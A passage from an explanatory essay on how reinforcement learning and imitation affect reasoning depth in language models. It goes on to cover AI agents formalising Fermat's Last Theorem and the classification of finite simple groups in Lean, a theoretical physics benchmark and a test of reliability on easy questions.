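Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested more directly whether such habits matter. They used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, one small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, reached about 60% accuracy, while another, Llama-3.2-3B, reached only 30%. Before the training, Qwen had often checked results and abandoned failing attempts, and Llama had rarely done either.

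The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that showed these habits before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. Extra length alone didn't help, since Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples contained placeholder text of the same length instead. However, Countdown suits trial and error unusually well, while a task like long multiplication depends more on carrying out each step accurately.

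Models can also learn these habits by imitating examples that contain them. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples in their collection brought no substantial further gain.

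They also made the model reason for longer by blocking it whenever it was about to stop and adding "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added word and found three. This method raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems on a 30-problem test. The score levelled off after about six forced continuations, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

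DeepSeek found that imitation could work better than reinforcement learning for a smaller model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning instead. So imitation itself wasn't what limited GPT-3 in 2023. But the examples that worked in 2025 came from models that had already learned to reason at length, and DeepSeek-R1 had learned to do so through reinforcement learning.

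### Does the training add abilities or select them?

If 1,000 examples can nearly double a model's score, the model may already have had most of the ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

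Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised a model's single-attempt accuracy on its training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach and closes off some others.

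Lucky guesses are a problem for this test because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They used only two problems to check that the base model would plausibly write the trained model's solutions, and they left open whether much more training would change the result.

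Even if training adds no new ability on these benchmarks, it may do so on deeper problems. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%. By the compounding formula, both the base and trained models would almost certainly solve a 500-step problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so pass@1024 would show no new ability. On a 5,000-step problem, the trained model would still almost certainly succeed at least once, but the base model's chance per attempt would be less than one in 10^21. At that depth, better reliability amounts to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build long solutions that were absent before.

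Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models whose entire training data they controlled. They trained small transformers on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various sizes. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues (a different Yue) would expect. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems far too hard for the model gave no such benefit.

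In another controlled experiment, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, had a transformer shorten strings of letters by fixed rules until one letter was left. On the hardest problems, writing every step would have exceeded the limit of 256 tokens. The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved many of them within 16 attempts. It had learned to get around the token limit by merging steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could rewrite "bae" as "a" directly.

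Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it learned to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened not to matter. Reinforcement learning also used the failed answers, so it made steps less likely if they were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

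Whether models learn to combine skills depends on the problems they train on. Dziri later worked on *OMEGA* (2025), which found that models trained by reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one but usually failed on problems that required two together. Training on problems that combine skills works better. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model to combine functions it already knew, and it could then combine more of them than it had in training. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to training raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.

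In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the model had first seen worked two-part examples, probably because without them it almost never reached a right answer and there was little to reward. Depth also remains difficult in itself. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than in training, but learned solutions made of short, independent parts before those that form one long chain.

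In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training depends on a small share of the tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they had a four-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems, but replaced its token whenever the trained version preferred a different one.

| Method | Accuracy in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
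| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The base model could evidently produce most of an answer once something steered it. But favouring its most likely answers gave no consistent gain on AIME, and neither did fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". The training had taught the model which choice to make at particular points. The paper's subtitle calls these "a few decisions", which is an understatement, since 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens. The trained model in this study solved under a fifth of the problems, so its training may have added much less than R1-Zero's did.

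The 2025 and 2026 experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. On problems that the base model can already solve with many attempts, reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable. It can also extend the range of problems the model can solve, when the model already has the component skills and the training problems are only slightly too hard for it. Nobody has shown how much of a frontier model's improvement comes from each effect.

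### Which causes can be separated

More text alone doesn't explain the gains. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that majority voting over 64 answers to each AIME problem raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Those answers were produced separately, whereas steps in a long chain can build on earlier ones. The placeholder experiment by Gandhi and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and their examples of backtracking are the best evidence that learned self-correction is a cause. R1-Zero's results can't separate the effects of length and self-correction, because the two increased together and checking itself requires extra text.

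The base model also matters. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. Size doesn't fully explain this, because the company later had some success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning. R1-Zero might have imitated OpenAI's models, since the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers they had written, but Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1 and so can't have learned from o1's output.

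The effect of extra task data is the hardest to isolate in commercial models. In the controlled study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, models given a round of ordinary training on suitable problems before reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models given reinforcement learning alone, with the same total computation. Outsiders don't know how many planning or arithmetic problems GPT-5 was trained on. Its large lead over GPT-4.1 in planning could come from a better base model, more practice problems, longer chains of reasoning, better self-correction, or some combination of these. To show how much each contributed, OpenAI would have to publish ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time and keep the rest the same.

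### Could the forecasters have seen it coming?

Most of the techniques behind this change were public by 2022. Researchers knew that writing out intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" helped models, and Dziri and colleagues' own tests confirmed this for familiar problem sizes. Self-consistency (2022) samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Its success showed that a model's attempts differ and that the right answer can be among them even when a single attempt fails. STaR (2022) fine-tuned a model on the chains it generated that reached the right answer.

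GPT-4 got only 4% of four-digit multiplication problems right, but that still left some correct answers for training to reward. If its chance had been the same on every problem, at least one of 16 independent attempts would have been right 48% of the time. Dziri and colleagues couldn't run reinforcement learning on GPT-4, but they could have sampled answers from GPT-3, kept the right ones and trained it on those. They didn't test this, so they had little basis for ruling out written steps altogether. Kambhampati and colleagues, by contrast, allowed for an exception if training included corrections.

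The size of the improvement was much harder to foresee. Gandhi and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind had levelled off after a few rounds. Voting among many answers barely helped GPT-4o on hard problems. DeepSeek's researchers were trying to make reinforcement learning work, but saw no meaningful improvement on AIME with their first two models.

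## What long proofs and research calculations show about depth

Most of the tests so far used problems that take at most a few hundred steps. By autumn 2026, teams of AI agents were finishing proofs that contain tens of thousands of theorems, and single agents were doing calculations that take an expert physicist about a day. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and work over many rounds. Because these are working systems and not controlled experiments, it is easier to establish what they got right than how much of it one model could have done alone.

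### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long and builds on much earlier mathematics. Before a computer can check such a proof, someone has to rewrite it in a language such as Lean, spelling out every step and proving the earlier results too. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a project to do this in 2024, with funding until 2029.

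In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents working under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. They used a general-purpose model, not a specialised theorem prover, and wrote about six billion tokens. Anthropic's companion report, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, counts 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of code. The line count overstates the mathematics, since about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations from elsewhere in the project.

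The agents worked from a shared graph. Each entry contained the statement of one theorem and links to the theorems its proof relied on. Agents wrote the statements, reviewed each other's, and chose which ones to prove next. Earlier attempts without this graph had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from the Columbia University laboratory that hosts the platform, adds that the agents in those attempts duplicated one another's work. The graph served much the same purpose as the running record in the cup game. No agent could keep six billion tokens in its context, but each could look up in the graph what the others had already settled.

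### How deep such a proof is

A proof can be very long without being deep. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has also formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in Lean. The result has about 16 million lines, more than the Fermat proof. But Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as a library of reusable results with no single final theorem, so its size doesn't measure how long its chains of reasoning are.

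*FormaTheoria* (2026) measures depth directly in a Lean development of parts of the classification of finite simple groups. The depth of a theorem or definition is the length of the longest chain of others it depends on, not counting those in Lean's standard mathematical library. The Bender–Suzuki theorem has a depth of 458, and the Feit–Thompson theorem has a depth of 430. But the median depth among the 30,298 theorems and definitions behind Bender–Suzuki is only two.

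Axiom has formalized the whole classification, a list of all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directing dozens of agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Feit–Thompson is part of that proof, so Axiom's version probably has chains of several hundred theorems too, although dividing the argument differently would change the number.

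A chain of several hundred theorems is far longer than the four-digit multiplications that GPT-4 failed at in 2023. But the theorems don't have to be proved in order, whereas each entry in a running record of the cup game depends on the one before it. An agent on the Fermat project could prove a theorem before the theorems it relied on had been proved, because it needed only their statements. Two of the deepest parts were still unfinished on the last evening. When an agent proved the last open statement at 10 pm on August 17, everything that depended on it, including Fermat's Last Theorem, was complete within seconds because those proofs had already been written.

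To reach a depth of 458, the agents had to plan a long chain of statements that fit together and then prove each link, often in parallel, so the figure doesn't mean that a model carried out 458 steps in sequence. The best evidence about a single agent is a 7,300-line proof that the platform accepted on the first submission. The agents had expected that part of the work to take weeks, but it took a little over two hours, mostly because the same agent had already worked out the most difficult section in an earlier proof. Agents could also run Lean on their drafts, so the proof may not have been right on the first attempt.

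### What the checker contributes

A single wrong theorem would leave a gap in the Fermat proof. Without checking, agents would need an error rate below about one in 43,000 per theorem for an even chance of getting all 29,511 right. With Lean checking the proof, an agent can fail repeatedly on every theorem and the finished proof will still be correct. The agents wrote about 200,000 tokens for each theorem in the final proof, counting plans and reviews, which is enough for many failed attempts. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about their per-step error rate.

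This arrangement closely resembles Kambhampati and colleagues' LLM-Modulo, though the Fermat project counts against their view that models can't usefully criticise their own output. Lean rejects invalid proofs but doesn't detect when a statement awaiting proof is false. Other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began, and Anthropic reports that they caught several false ones early.

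The reviewers made mistakes as well. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, after a colleague's objection, an agent rechecked a lemma it had approved and found that it had cancelled a term from the wrong side of an equation. A few hours earlier, an agent had made the same kind of slip in its own working and corrected it unprompted. Dziri and colleagues had assumed that the chance of recovering from an error was very small. In this system it was clearly not negligible, though we can't estimate it from the log, which is a selection of highlights.

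Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that let a very short bogus proof of the theorem pass. Anthropic also had its proof checked by nanoda, a separate program that reimplements Lean's core in another programming language, and it accepted every part. A third tool confirmed that the theorem proved is the one in a reference file fixed in advance, so the agents had not proved something easier with the same name.

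Human proofs of this length also depend on checking. Wiles presented a first version of his proof in 1993, and a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Axiom's project found 34 noteworthy places where the published classification needed fixing. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe one of these, a flaw in a published argument, and the different route their proof takes in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. It would be odd to require a model to produce flawless chains of reasoning without review when mathematicians don't.

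### What people contributed

People did some of the work in both projects. Peng and the rest of the Fermat team wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, but they set priorities with remarks such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." The proof also adapts 106 files from earlier human-led projects. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians gave their agents an initial blueprint of the classification and directed them throughout.

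Above all, the agents had a known proof to follow. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn a lot from the Fermat result about what formalisation can now do, but not about mathematics. Finding a proof is a different problem, which AI has also solved in other cases. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

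The success rate of projects like these is also hard to work out, because companies usually announce only the ones that finish. Anthropic is more open than most about its failures. Its early attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting automatically generated code, so the 11 days don't cover all the work. But we don't know how many equally ambitious projects, at Anthropic or elsewhere, ended with nothing to announce.

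### A day's work in theoretical physics

A fixed set of problems avoids this difficulty because the failures count too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems for *TheoPhysEval* from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. Each problem has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, and they estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Five agents attempted every problem without hints, once with web search and once without, and could write and run programs both times.

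| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Tokens written per problem, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 194,000 |

Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 per answer. No agent solved the problem it missed, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended answer stretched the meaning of some terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then discovered that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Each agent had only one run, so chance could have affected the scores, and Astra's underlying success rate could plausibly be as low as 89%.

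One of the problems concerns the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole gives up information. An earlier paper had calculated it in five dimensions, and the agent had to calculate it in four. It needed to find or remember that paper's equations, adapt them, handle the points where they break down, and write a program to solve them numerically. A researcher who co-wrote the earlier paper took about a day to do this. The calculation has only a few broad stages, but a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong.

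The program carries out the longest sequence of operations in such a problem. Models that had failed on large puzzles also solved them when they could run code, so Astra's score is good evidence that it can set up a long calculation correctly, but weaker evidence of whether it could carry one out in its own chain of thought. The amount of text a model writes isn't a good measure of depth either. DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as many tokens as Astra and solved little more than half as many problems.

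Some of the weaker agents' errors match the older predictions. Gemini and GLM had the five-dimensional paper but used its formulas without adapting them to four dimensions, which looks like the reliance on familiar material that critics had described. GLM also made a sign error at the start of a set of linked problems, and without a checker, the error spread through the rest. This largely explains why it did worse with web search than without.

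The scores count only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked into training data. They also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. In their experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier related problem when the first proves too hard. These weaknesses have little to do with the number of steps in a calculation.

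### Easy questions asked repeatedly

In a Lean project, an occasional slip only means one more attempt, because Lean checks each proof. Most work has no such checker, so it matters how often the best models fail at things that should be easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that most people can answer, written in groups of four close variants. One task is to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

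The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a group of four variants counted only if the model answered all four correctly on all four tries, their average fell to 86%. All five could solve every group within four tries, so they had the ability but didn't apply it consistently. If errors were independent, a model with a 3% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 answers in a group right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, much as the "hard steps" did in Checker Jumping.

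Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. A model that miscounts mugs has misread the picture, and a longer chain of thought can't correct that. The exam is therefore better evidence about reliability than about depth. Only 32 of its questions test whether a model can manipulate symbols strictly by rule, the skill closest to long multiplication and the cup game.
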